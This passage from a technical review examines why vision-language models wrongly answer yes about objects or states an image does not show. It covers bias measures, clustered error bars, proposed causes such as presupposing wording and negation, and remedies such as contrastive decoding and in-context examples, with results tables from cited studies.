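| Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 45.5% | 66% | 76.6% |
| Always no | 0% | 87% | 50% | 50% |

Clef is about as accurate as a model that always says no, and its yes-or-no answers separate the cases less well than Qwen's. Its probabilities rank the cases better than Qwen's, though, so a separate cut-off for each question could make Clef more useful. Anyone who relies on its current answers would still miss most of the findings. Test results should include scores for both the ranking and the yes-or-no answers, because a model can rank cases well and still answer poorly.

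Matched images allow another score, the share of pairs in which the positive image gets the higher P(yes). Ukai and colleagues made this comparison between video frames, and guessing scores 50%. This score can be much higher than the AUROC. Suppose P(yes) is 95% for a closed oven and 90% for the same oven open, and in a darker kitchen it is 60% for closed and 50% for open. Opening the door lowers P(yes) in both kitchens, so both pairs are in the right order. But the darker kitchen lowers it more, so the open oven in the bright kitchen outranks the closed one in the dark kitchen, and the AUROC is only 75%.

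Probability scores can be wrong if the software reads the wrong vocabulary entries. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), Jayakumar and Thilak compared two entries for "yes" and "no" that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced in 9,000 POPE questions, because its actual answers were capitalized and began with a space. On the adversarial version, reading the wrong entries raised the yes rate from 45% to 76% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%. Based on the published counts, c fell from 0.19 to −0.95, so a slight tendency to say no looked like a strong habit of saying yes.

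For other models, faulty readouts gave an F1 of exactly 66.67% or 0%, the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer. Either score is a reason to check the software before attributing the result to the model.

### Asking the opposite question

A negative c for "Is the oven door closed?" may come from a bias toward the word "yes" or a bias toward treating oven doors as closed. Asking "Is the oven door open?" about the same two images distinguishes these explanations.

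| | Closed door: "closed?" / "open?" | Open door: "closed?" / "open?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | yes / no | no / yes |
| Model that always says yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Model that assumes doors are closed | yes / no | yes / no |

The second model never contradicts itself, but it makes a prior-following error on both questions about the open door. Only a model that uses the image gets all four answers right, except by guessing, which works one time in 16.

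In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models opposite questions about optical illusions, such as whether two shapes are the same size and whether they are different sizes. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, for 92.3% of the images. Both answers were right for 61.2% of the images and wrong for 31.1%. So at most 7.7% of its answer pairs could show a preference for one word, and most of its errors had another cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions for 46.8% of the images, so its answer to either question alone is weak evidence of what it saw.

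The two causes can also be measured separately. If the tester counts "no, it isn't open" as a vote for "closed", each wording gives its own criterion for the claim that the door is closed:

criterion with "closed?" = t + b

criterion with "open?" = t − b

Here t is the bias toward or against "closed", and b is the bias toward an answer word. If the two criteria are −0.9 and 0.1 (invented numbers), t is −0.4 and b is −0.5, so the model is biased toward both "closed" and the word "yes". Dong and colleagues used this approach, with a different measure of the criterion, on 16 text models. In four of them, a bias toward the word "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve still showed reluctance after the word bias was removed.

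A model can also have a habit of saying "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording neutral questions as yes-or-no questions moved text models toward "no", in most cases even when this contradicted their other answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that the order of the options can matter too. A prompt that ends with "Answer yes or no" should therefore also be tested with "Answer no or yes".

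Opposite questions, such as "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?", work only when there is a clear cut-off between the two states. If the door is ajar, a viewer could reasonably answer no to both.

### Error bars for several edits of one photograph

BEAF's 26,118 image-question pairs come from only 500 photographs. If a photograph shows a dark or cluttered kitchen, a model may fail on many questions about it and its edited copies. The same answer about an original photograph can also be used in several before-and-after comparisons. Treating every question as independent therefore makes the results look more precise than they are.

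According to Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, whether to group observations depends on how the researchers sampled them or designed the experiment. BEAF's makers first chose photographs and then edited each one several times, so each photograph and all its copies should form one cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of an average score:

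SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum includes every pair of different questions from the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get questions about the same photograph right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. In one reading test that Miller analyzed, it was three times SE.

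LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy of 74.9% on BEAF has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points if all answers are treated as independent. But BEAF has about 52 questions per photograph. If answers about the same photograph had a correlation of 0.1, a made-up value, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. If they were all right or all wrong together, it would be 1.9 points, as if the test had only 500 questions.

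For d′, the AUROC and other scores that are not simple averages, the tester can use a bootstrap to compute a confidence interval. The program draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and includes all the edits and questions for each one. It then recomputes the score, and repeats this, for example, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Erickson and Salehi used this method with patient cases, keeping all the questions about a case together.

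To compare two models, they applied each random draw to both and recorded the difference. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a photograph that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

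## Why do models say yes to what the image does not show?

A negative criterion shows that a model answers yes too readily, but not why. Part of the reason is that models are biased toward objects that usually appear together and toward the usual appearance of familiar things. Researchers have also blamed the wording of the question, a tendency to answer even when the image gives no basis for it, a failure to refer back to the image, and trouble with the word "not".

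### Questions that take the object for granted

Some questions, like those in NOPE, assume that an object is present. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) measures the effect of such wording with HalluScope, which has four questions about each photograph. For a baseball scene, three questions ask whether the image contains a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but likely in such a scene). The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A reply to the fourth counts as correct if it says there is no cap.

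The table gives the share of correct answers for about 3,000 photographs.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | Likely absent object, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
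| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models see well enough and that the wording causes most of the errors. The drop between the last two columns supports the claim about wording, since the picture and the absent object are the same in both. But the fourth question also has a different form. It asks for a logo, so "no" is no longer an obvious reply, and this may explain part of the drop. The claim that the models see well enough is less certain, because a model that can find a bat and rule out a statue may still have trouble seeing whether the batter's head is bare.

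Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, separated the wording from the choice of object. They took 258 MSCOCO photographs and paired an object in each with an absent look-alike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. The presupposing questions ask where the absent object is, for example whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the picture. The same templates also ask about an absent object that looks like nothing in the picture. These are the averages for ten models without step-by-step reasoning, calculated from their published scores:

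| Object | Asked whether it is there | Asked where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 97.2% | not tested |
| Absent, no look-alike | not tested | 71.9% |
| Absent, with a look-alike | 76.0% | 45.2% |

Both the question's wording and the use of look-alikes affect accuracy. Asking where the magazine is, instead of whether there is one, lowers accuracy by 31 points. With the wording fixed, replacing an ordinary absent object with a look-alike lowers it by 27 points, or 28 when a language model from a different developer grades the replies. There are no results for plain questions about ordinary absent objects, so it is unclear whether the two effects simply add up or strengthen each other.

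Reasoning lowered accuracy on presupposed look-alikes from 60.9% to 40.2% in the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without it. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly, so most of these errors were not simple confusions of one object with another. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a license plate was left or right of a street sign. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no license plate, continued "But I have to answer the question", and used a nearby sign instead.

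Some of these replies may be cooperative rather than mistaken. If someone asks where the magazine is and there is only a newspaper, pointing to the newspaper can be helpful. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the object and then gave the look-alike's position. The main grader accepted many of these mixed replies, and the model scored 68.6% on presupposed look-alikes. Under the stricter second grader, it scored 54.3%. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the gap reflects ordinary conversational habits.

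*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the mechanism. The researchers selected pictures in which a model had counted the objects correctly, then asked it to describe too many, such as four waterlilies when there were three. When a picture contained more than four objects, the three models tested went along with the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases.

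The researchers then disabled attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information from one token to another, by replacing each head's output with its average. They looked for heads whose removal made the model return to the true count. Disabling between three and ten heads cut agreement with the false number from 43–64% to 1–10% and raised the share of replies with the true number from 31–46% to 71–78%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had only a small effect. Two of the models have the same language model but different image encoders, and they shared half of their ten most influential heads. This suggests that the copying originates in the language model.

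Disabling these heads barely changed POPE accuracy, which stayed at 89.3% in one model and rose by one point in the other two. The heads therefore explain why a model repeats a false claim in a request, but not why it says yes to a plain question about an absent object. A question like "Is the oven door closed?" mentions a closed door without claiming there is one. All three models had about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

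### Answering when there is nothing to see

A model might also detect that the image doesn't support an answer and give one anyway. Hong and Quan (2026) call this visual sycophancy in *To See or To Please*. They gave nine open VLMs 1,000 questions each, including 350 from POPE, with four kinds of image: the original, a black one, random noise, and an unrelated photograph with none of the objects in the question.

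Their classification compares the original with the black image in three steps. The first step measures whether the model registers that the picture is missing. Let S(a) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a statement a, such as "The image is completely black." The latent anomaly detection score (LAD) is the largest increase in S for any statement in a fixed list:

LAD = max over a of [S(a | black image) − S(a | original)]

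The second step measures whether the picture affects what the model is about to write. The visual necessity score (VNS) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities p with the original and q with the black image:

VNS = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and Hong and Quan average it over the 30% of positions in the reply where the difference is largest. A VNS of zero means the picture makes no difference. In the third step, a language model judges whether the reply to the black image gives an answer or points out the problem.

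| Category | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black image | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 1.5 or less | any | any | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | any | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | refuses or reports a blank image | 47.8% |

The competition score (CS) is S for the model's own reply minus S for the listed statement that gained most from the black image. Hong and Quan first counted a positive CS as sycophancy, which put the share of sycophancy at 75.9%. They withdrew that figure because a model's own reply is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the reply is a refusal.

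The shares depend strongly on the model. Visual sycophancy accounted for 71.8% of Pixtral-12B's cases but 0.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. It was more common in the larger model of both Qwen2.5-VL (40.1%, against 25.5% in the smaller) and Llama-3.2-Vision (48.0%, against 34.3%). The shares also depend on the cut-offs. Raising the VNS cut-off from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%, mostly by relabeling cases as language shortcuts.

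"Sycophancy" suggests a motive that the experiment didn't test. No user expressed a wish or an opinion, and Hong and Quan say they don't mean the model is seeking approval. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers, and these classifiers distinguished black images from the originals with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and a black image is far easier to detect than an open oven door. The results therefore don't show that a model detects a changed state and answers yes anyway.

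The unrelated photographs are closer to negative images because they show a real scene without the object in question. The last column of this table gives the share of replies that reported objects implied by the question but absent from the photograph. The other two columns give the share of replies that invented content.

| Model | Black image | Noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
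| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% |

Qwen3-VL-32B almost never invented content for a black image, but it reported objects that weren't there in one in seven unrelated photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did much worse than Qwen3-VL-32B on black images but slightly better on unrelated photographs. Refusing to describe a blank image and rejecting a false description of a real photograph are evidently different skills.

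### Failure to look again

Models that reason step by step often write phrases such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models actually check. They took 800 questions with images from four existing benchmarks, most of them about mathematics. Annotators used an image editor to make a similar version of each image that changed the answer to the question.

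The model first reasons about the edited image. The researchers then replace it with the original, keep the model's reasoning, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. If the model rechecks the image, it should detect that its reasoning no longer fits. In a second version of the test, the user asks for the check in a new turn.

| Model | New image alone | After the swap, check within the reasoning | After the swap, check requested by the user |
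|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The "Thinking" models, which their developers trained for long reasoning, lost the most accuracy. The largest one recovered almost all of it when the user asked for the check, with the same image and earlier reasoning, so it could see the difference but hadn't used it. The added sentence did not cause the loss, since swapping the image where the model had written such a phrase by itself gave a similar result (35.3%).

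Shi and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the image. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, attention to image tokens rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own announcement. Because this is only a correlation, they also doubled the attention weights on the image tokens in the smaller models. Accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version. Too little attention to the image is therefore one cause of the failure, but doubling the weights recovered less than half of the accuracy the Thinking model had lost.

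In normal use, the image stays the same throughout, so a model's earlier notes describe the right picture and relying on them is usually sensible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how errors persist than about how they begin. If a model first writes, mistakenly, that the oven door looks closed, writing that it will check the image is unlikely to correct the error. A model that answers yes or no immediately has no earlier notes, so its wrong yes needs another explanation.

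### Trouble with the word "not"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which mainly tests CLIP and similar models that match images with texts. In one task, the model must choose the right description of an image from four. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description listed objects that were there, but only 3% of the time when it listed an object as absent. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so CLIP was systematically choosing wrong descriptions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that such models represent "a dog" and "no dog" almost identically.

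NegBench also includes 10,000 pairs of generated images, checked with an object detector, in which one image contains an object and the other does not. Models had more trouble finding the right image when the search text included a statement about what the image lacked. Even ConCLIP, a model trained on negation, ranked the right image in its top five results 18% less often.

These results don't carry over directly to VLMs that write answers. Many of those use CLIP's image encoder but process the question with a separate language model. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such VLMs by keeping the image and negating the question, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, and the negation reversed which one was correct. Over 7,379 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model,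 Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

A model that always ignored "not" would choose the original answer every time, so Qwen2-VL-72B would have scored only 7.8%. Suppose it ignored "not" in a share q of the questions and otherwise did as well as before:

92.2 × (1 − q) + 7.8 × q = 72.7

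This gives a q of about 23%, so the model took account of the negation in roughly three questions out of four.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models see too few negations in training, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not". They did not test this by changing the data. Intervention experiments on text-only models support a different explanation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components that process negation correctly, while attention in later layers promotes a simpler, wrong answer. Disabling those attention modules greatly improved accuracy.

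A model can answer a question about the oven wrongly because it misreads "not", which is a language error, or because it misses that the door is open, which is an error about the picture. "Is the door closed?" tests whether the model recognizes the open door, and "Is it true that the door is not closed?" also tests whether it understands "not".

| | Closed door: "closed?" / "not closed?" | Open door: "closed?" / "not closed?" |
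|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | yes / no | no / yes |
| Model that ignores "not" | yes / yes | no / no |
| Model that misses the opened door | yes / no | yes / no |

A model that ignores "not" would still answer the ordinary question correctly for both images in a pair. A model that misses the change from a closed door to an open one would understand both the ordinary and the negated question, but answer both wrongly for the open-door image. Trouble with negation, which NegVQA tests, therefore can't explain a false yes to a question without a negation, and teaching a model to read "not" wouldn't help it recognize that the door is open.

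### Which causes have experimental support?

Changing only the wording or only the picture can show that the change affects the model's answer. Disabling or strengthening part of the model can also show how the wording or picture affects the answer. Reading a model's internal numbers without changing them, or comparing models that differ in many ways, gives only a correlation.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What remains a correlation or an inference |
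|---|---|---|
| Presupposing wording | The question, the named object, attention heads | Whether the same heads matter in large models |
| Answering despite a blank image | The image | Whether the model uses what the classifiers detect, and any wish to please |
| Failure to look again | The image, the source of the request, attention weights | How often this causes errors in normal use |
| Ignoring "not" | The question and, in text models, attention modules | The effect of rare negations in training data |
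| Objects that usually appear together | An object in the picture, in Causal-HalBench | The link to training data |
| Knowledge of familiar things | The number of legs, stripes or other parts | Stronger expectations in larger models |

The experiments that changed the models themselves mostly concern false claims in a request, long reasoning and negated questions. None of them explains why a model answers yes to a simple question like "Is the oven door closed?" when the door is open. The best evidence on that error still comes from altering pictures, which can show what the answer depends on but not which part of the model is responsible.

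### Is the default always yes?

Text models often lean the other way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* compared wordings of the same questions about legal texts. A neutral wording offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. These are GPT-4o's results on 3,394 English questions:

| Wording | Answer that rejects the statement | Share of such answers |
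|---|---|---|
| Choice of two options | second option | 37% |
| "Is this clause valid?" | no | 63% |
| "Do you agree that it is valid?" | no | 58% |
| "Do you disagree that it is valid?" | yes | 57% |

Daniel Braun, the study's author, attributed such shifts to a preference for the word "no", but the counts better fit a tendency to reject the statement. Under the last wording, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, but it would have done so 2,129 times if its answers had matched its choices under the neutral wording. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral choices implied. The neutral wording may itself have biased the models toward the first option, which would exaggerate the shift. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

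More recent text models differ in the direction and source of their bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* used moral dilemmas to measure these on a scale from −1 to 1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" (−0.70). GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word (−0.03), but when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it favored whichever one affirmed the statement (0.42). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found strong biases toward yes in some current models and toward no in others.

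VLMs also differ in how readily they say yes. Hong and Quan asked their nine models 200 questions from POPE's adversarial version. Based on the published scores, Pixtral-12B had a hit rate of 92% and a false-yes rate of 47%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hit rate of 74% and a false-yes rate of 2%. Some of the "no" answers counted as misses for Qwen may have been correct, since some of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong, but its bias was clearly not toward yes. Training can change the direction of a model's bias. *VaPR* (2025) reports that three families of VLMs favored yes on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions, but began to favor no after training on preferred and rejected answers.

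A system can also lean toward no. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, November 2026), a four-legged robot looked for a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone and a person, and Qwen3-VL-8B checked 256 camera images for the target. The model missed the target in 21 of the 63 images where people could see it and gave no false yes in the other 193.

The system accepted a target only if the model reported a confidence of at least 0.85 and an ambiguity of at most 0.15, described direct visual evidence and matched the requested identity. This rule reduces false yeses but increases misses, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen3-VL-8B is biased toward yes or no without it. The negatives were also fairly easy because the robot's four cameras faced different ways, and on average only about one had the target in view.

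The misses depended heavily on the object, so the strict rule alone doesn't explain them. The system missed the chair in 10 of 15 images and the stool in 10 of 16, but never missed the cone in 16. Broader descriptions, such as "chair" instead of "blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses and raised the hit rate from 67% to 84%, but they also led the system to accept a different chair.

Shrote and colleagues then made matched negative images without an editor. They sent the robot six times to each of eight positions from which the target was visible, then removed the target and repeated the visits. The verifier answered no for all 48 images without the object, but also for 26 of the 48 with it. Its pair score was therefore 46%, despite a false-yes rate of zero. At each of the three positions facing the blue chair, it answered no on all six visits with the chair in view and all six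 after its removal, so its answers there gave no information about whether the chair was present.

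## What makes models check the image more reliably?

A remedy improves a model's use of the image if it lowers the false-yes rate without lowering the hit rate. Accuracy alone can't show this. Suppose a model is asked whether an oven door is closed, and it says yes for 90% of closed doors and 40% of open ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 75%. A remedy that changes these rates to 76% and 20% raises accuracy to 78%, but the model's sensitivity stays about the same because it mainly just says yes less often. If the rates were 90% and 20%, the model would be better at telling open doors from closed ones.

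### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding needs no training. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a degraded input, and the program uses the difference to correct the answer. The best-known version, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adds noise to the image for the second run. Every vocabulary entry then gets a corrected score:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with real image − α × score with degraded image

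With the usual setting of α = 1, the margin in favor of yes becomes 2m − m_d, where m is the margin with the real image and m_d the margin with the degraded one. The idea is that a model given a degraded image relies more on what is usually true, so subtracting m_d should remove that influence. Suppose the image shows an open oven door and the model is asked whether the door is closed. If the margin is 1 with the real image and 2.5 with a noisy version (invented numbers), the corrected margin is −0.5, and the model correctly answers no.

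Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the method has a different effect. On POPE's random version, they found that LLaVA-v1.5-7B said yes to 39.2% of the questions with real photographs but only 28.2% with noisy ones. Noise made the model less likely to say yes, so m_d was usually too low to have the intended effect. If m_d in the example is −1 instead of 2.5, the corrected margin is 3, and the wrong yes becomes stronger.

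Whether this push toward yes helps depends on how often the model already answers yes. The table shows LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two POPE sets, one with photographs from MSCOCO and one with photographs from another collection, GQA. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates, which is possible because half of the correct answers are yes.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes rate | Hit rate | False-yes rate |
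|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| MSCOCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

A method meant to reduce hallucination raised the false-yes rate on both sets. Accuracy improved only on the first, where the model had been answering yes too rarely. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.75 to 2.45 on the first set and barely changed on the second, so the method mainly lowered the model's threshold for answering yes. Some of the additional answers scored as correct may be wrong, because POPE's "yes" labels contain errors.

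Yin and colleagues then tried two methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. On the MSCOCO questions, the second method was more accurate than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three POPE versions.

The other half of their argument is about how a program picks words. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Contrastive methods use a rule that discards every word whose probability is less than a fraction β of the top word's. In one example, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, and only "no" remains. Many published gains came from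 comparing contrastive decoding that used this rule with sampling that didn't.

When Yin and colleagues added only the rule to ordinary sampling, accuracy on GQA rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points. They attribute nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding to this rule. For VCD, the rule's share of the gain ranges from about half to nine tenths, depending on the model and the questions. The push toward answering yes may explain part of the rest.

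In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the correction for each question. Across 9,000 POPE questions, VCD raised LLaVA's margin toward yes by an average of 3.60 when its yes was correct and 3.32 when its yes was wrong. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong yeses further toward yes. Adding the same constant, 0.84, to every margin gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for VCD. This comparison slightly favors the constant because the researchers tuned it on the same questions. But replacing VCD's corrections with their own average, which needs no tuning, also did better than both, at 86.5%.

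The case against another version, self-introspective decoding (SID), is less complete. For its second run, SID keeps only the visual tokens that seem least informative. It raised the margin by 3.11 for correct yeses and 1.61 for wrong ones. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this difference because both groups moved toward yes. Their objection is fair for SID as people use it, but a correction that widens the gap between right and wrong answers could still help with a stricter cut-off. Comparing the AUROC over all questions before and after the correction would show whether it does. In practice, SID reached 85.9%, while applying its average correction to every question reached 86.4%.

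In free descriptions, greedy decoding again did better than the contrastive methods. LLaVA hallucinated an object in 50.0% of captions with greedy decoding, 51.8% with SID, 57.2% with VCD and 57.4% with plain sampling.

These results don't rule out every method of this kind. In *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, Fieback, Balar and colleagues (2025) replace the degraded image with a small classifier, trained on the model's internal numbers to estimate whether a word is hallucinated, and subtract the classifier's score instead. This correction is at least designed to differ between present and absent objects, which addresses the main objection to VCD. They report F1 gains of up to 23 points on POPE, but their main comparison uses sampling and the same rule for discarding words as VCD, so some of the gain may come from the same source.

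### Showing the model more

Another approach is to make the evidence easier to see. Sun and colleagues created PriVE-Bench to test whether models report what an altered image shows or what is usual. They also gave models the original and altered images together, without saying which was which. In PriVE-Tools, they instead added a visual aid to the altered image, such as a crop or an enlarged detail of the relevant part. The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with the altered image alone, and includes only the better of the two aids for each model.

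| Model | Both images: correct | Both images: usual answer | Better aid | With aid: correct | With aid: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +7.8 | −8.2 | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.1 | −18.7 | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.5 | −14.7 | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +4.4 | −3.3 | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
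| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.0 | −4.2 | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.0 | +6.9 | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +11.4 | −9.4 | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Showing models both images helped seven of the eight, but correct answers did not always rise as much as usual answers fell. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual answer 18.7 points less often but was right only 10.1 points more often. The other 8.6 points were vague or contradictory replies. Comparing two images is also easier in one respect, because the difference between them shows where to look. Someone checking an oven rarely has a second photograph of the same kitchen with the oven door in the other position.

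The crops and enlarged details helped both commercial models but did little for most open ones, even though the table shows only the better of the two. Results also varied by subject. Crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, while enlarged details lowered accuracy on counting by 3.1 points, so small details don't fully explain the models' difficulty with counting.

Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 11.8 points is the largest from any aid, but it doesn't meet the test set out above. Sun and colleagues tried the aids only on altered images, so it is unknown whether they reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Enlarging one spot may be a cue that something there is unusual, and a model that relied on this cue would also misjudge ordinary objects more often. The aids also depended on knowing where the relevant part of the image was. In everyday use, the model or another program would first have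 to find it.

A robot's VLM can compare the scene with a picture of the finished task. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* with a simulated robot that had to close a faucet. The VLM judged every case correctly when it had reference frames from a successful run, but only 42% of cases without them. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single task.

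A second comparison on the same task separates successes from failures:

| Position of the robot arm | Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Far from its position in the successful run | 20% | 80% |
| Close to it | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the hit rate and the false-yes rate are both 20%, so the VLM's answers contained no information about whether the faucet was closed. In the second row, the hit rate is 100% and the false-yes rate is 0%. Liu and colleagues therefore have their system show the VLM only the frame most similar to the successful run. If no frame is similar enough, the system counts the attempt as a failure without consulting the VLM.

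This selection avoids confusing views, but it could also make the negatives harder, because a failed attempt reaches the VLM only if some frame looks much like success, such as a faucet that is almost closed. Testing the detector on near misses would show whether it can reject them.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The clearest improvement without training comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before the test question, they showed models up to 32 other images, each with the same kind of question and its correct answer. If the test image showed a peacock with three legs, the examples might include a dog with five legs and a parrot with two.

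The researchers used five tasks, with 650 ordinary and 510 altered images in total. Gemini generated or redrew the ordinary images and also made the altered ones, so traces of the image generator don't reveal which images are altered. Two people labeled every image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the images for which both labels matched it. The examples mixed ordinary and altered images and covered the answer options as evenly as possible.

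The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models, in percentage points.

| Task | 32B: altered | 32B: ordinary | 235B: altered | 235B: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Color of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
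| Position of one object relative to another | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 15.1 points for the smaller model and 27.2 for the larger across all altered images. The separate results average about 18 and 23, so these overall figures are approximate. On ordinary images, the smaller model lost 1.6 points of accuracy and the larger gained 2.9. Models from four other families also improved, although smaller models did so less consistently. Qwen3-VL-8B became 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of altered objects.

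The examples might only have taught the models to expect unusual pictures. The drop in accuracy on ordinary animals fits this explanation, since a model that expects extra legs will sometimes report them on a normal dog. But this can't explain most of the gain, because the questions have five or six possible answers, and a model that only rejected the usual one would still have to find the right one. The direction task is an exception because all of its altered objects face up or down and none of its ordinary ones do, so learning that those answers are common could have helped considerably.

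The researchers tested how recognizing an animal affects the count by blocking the visual tokens that most clearly identified it while the model answered. They gave the model no examples. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on leg counting rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less, so recognizing a familiar animal seems to bias the model toward the usual number of legs.

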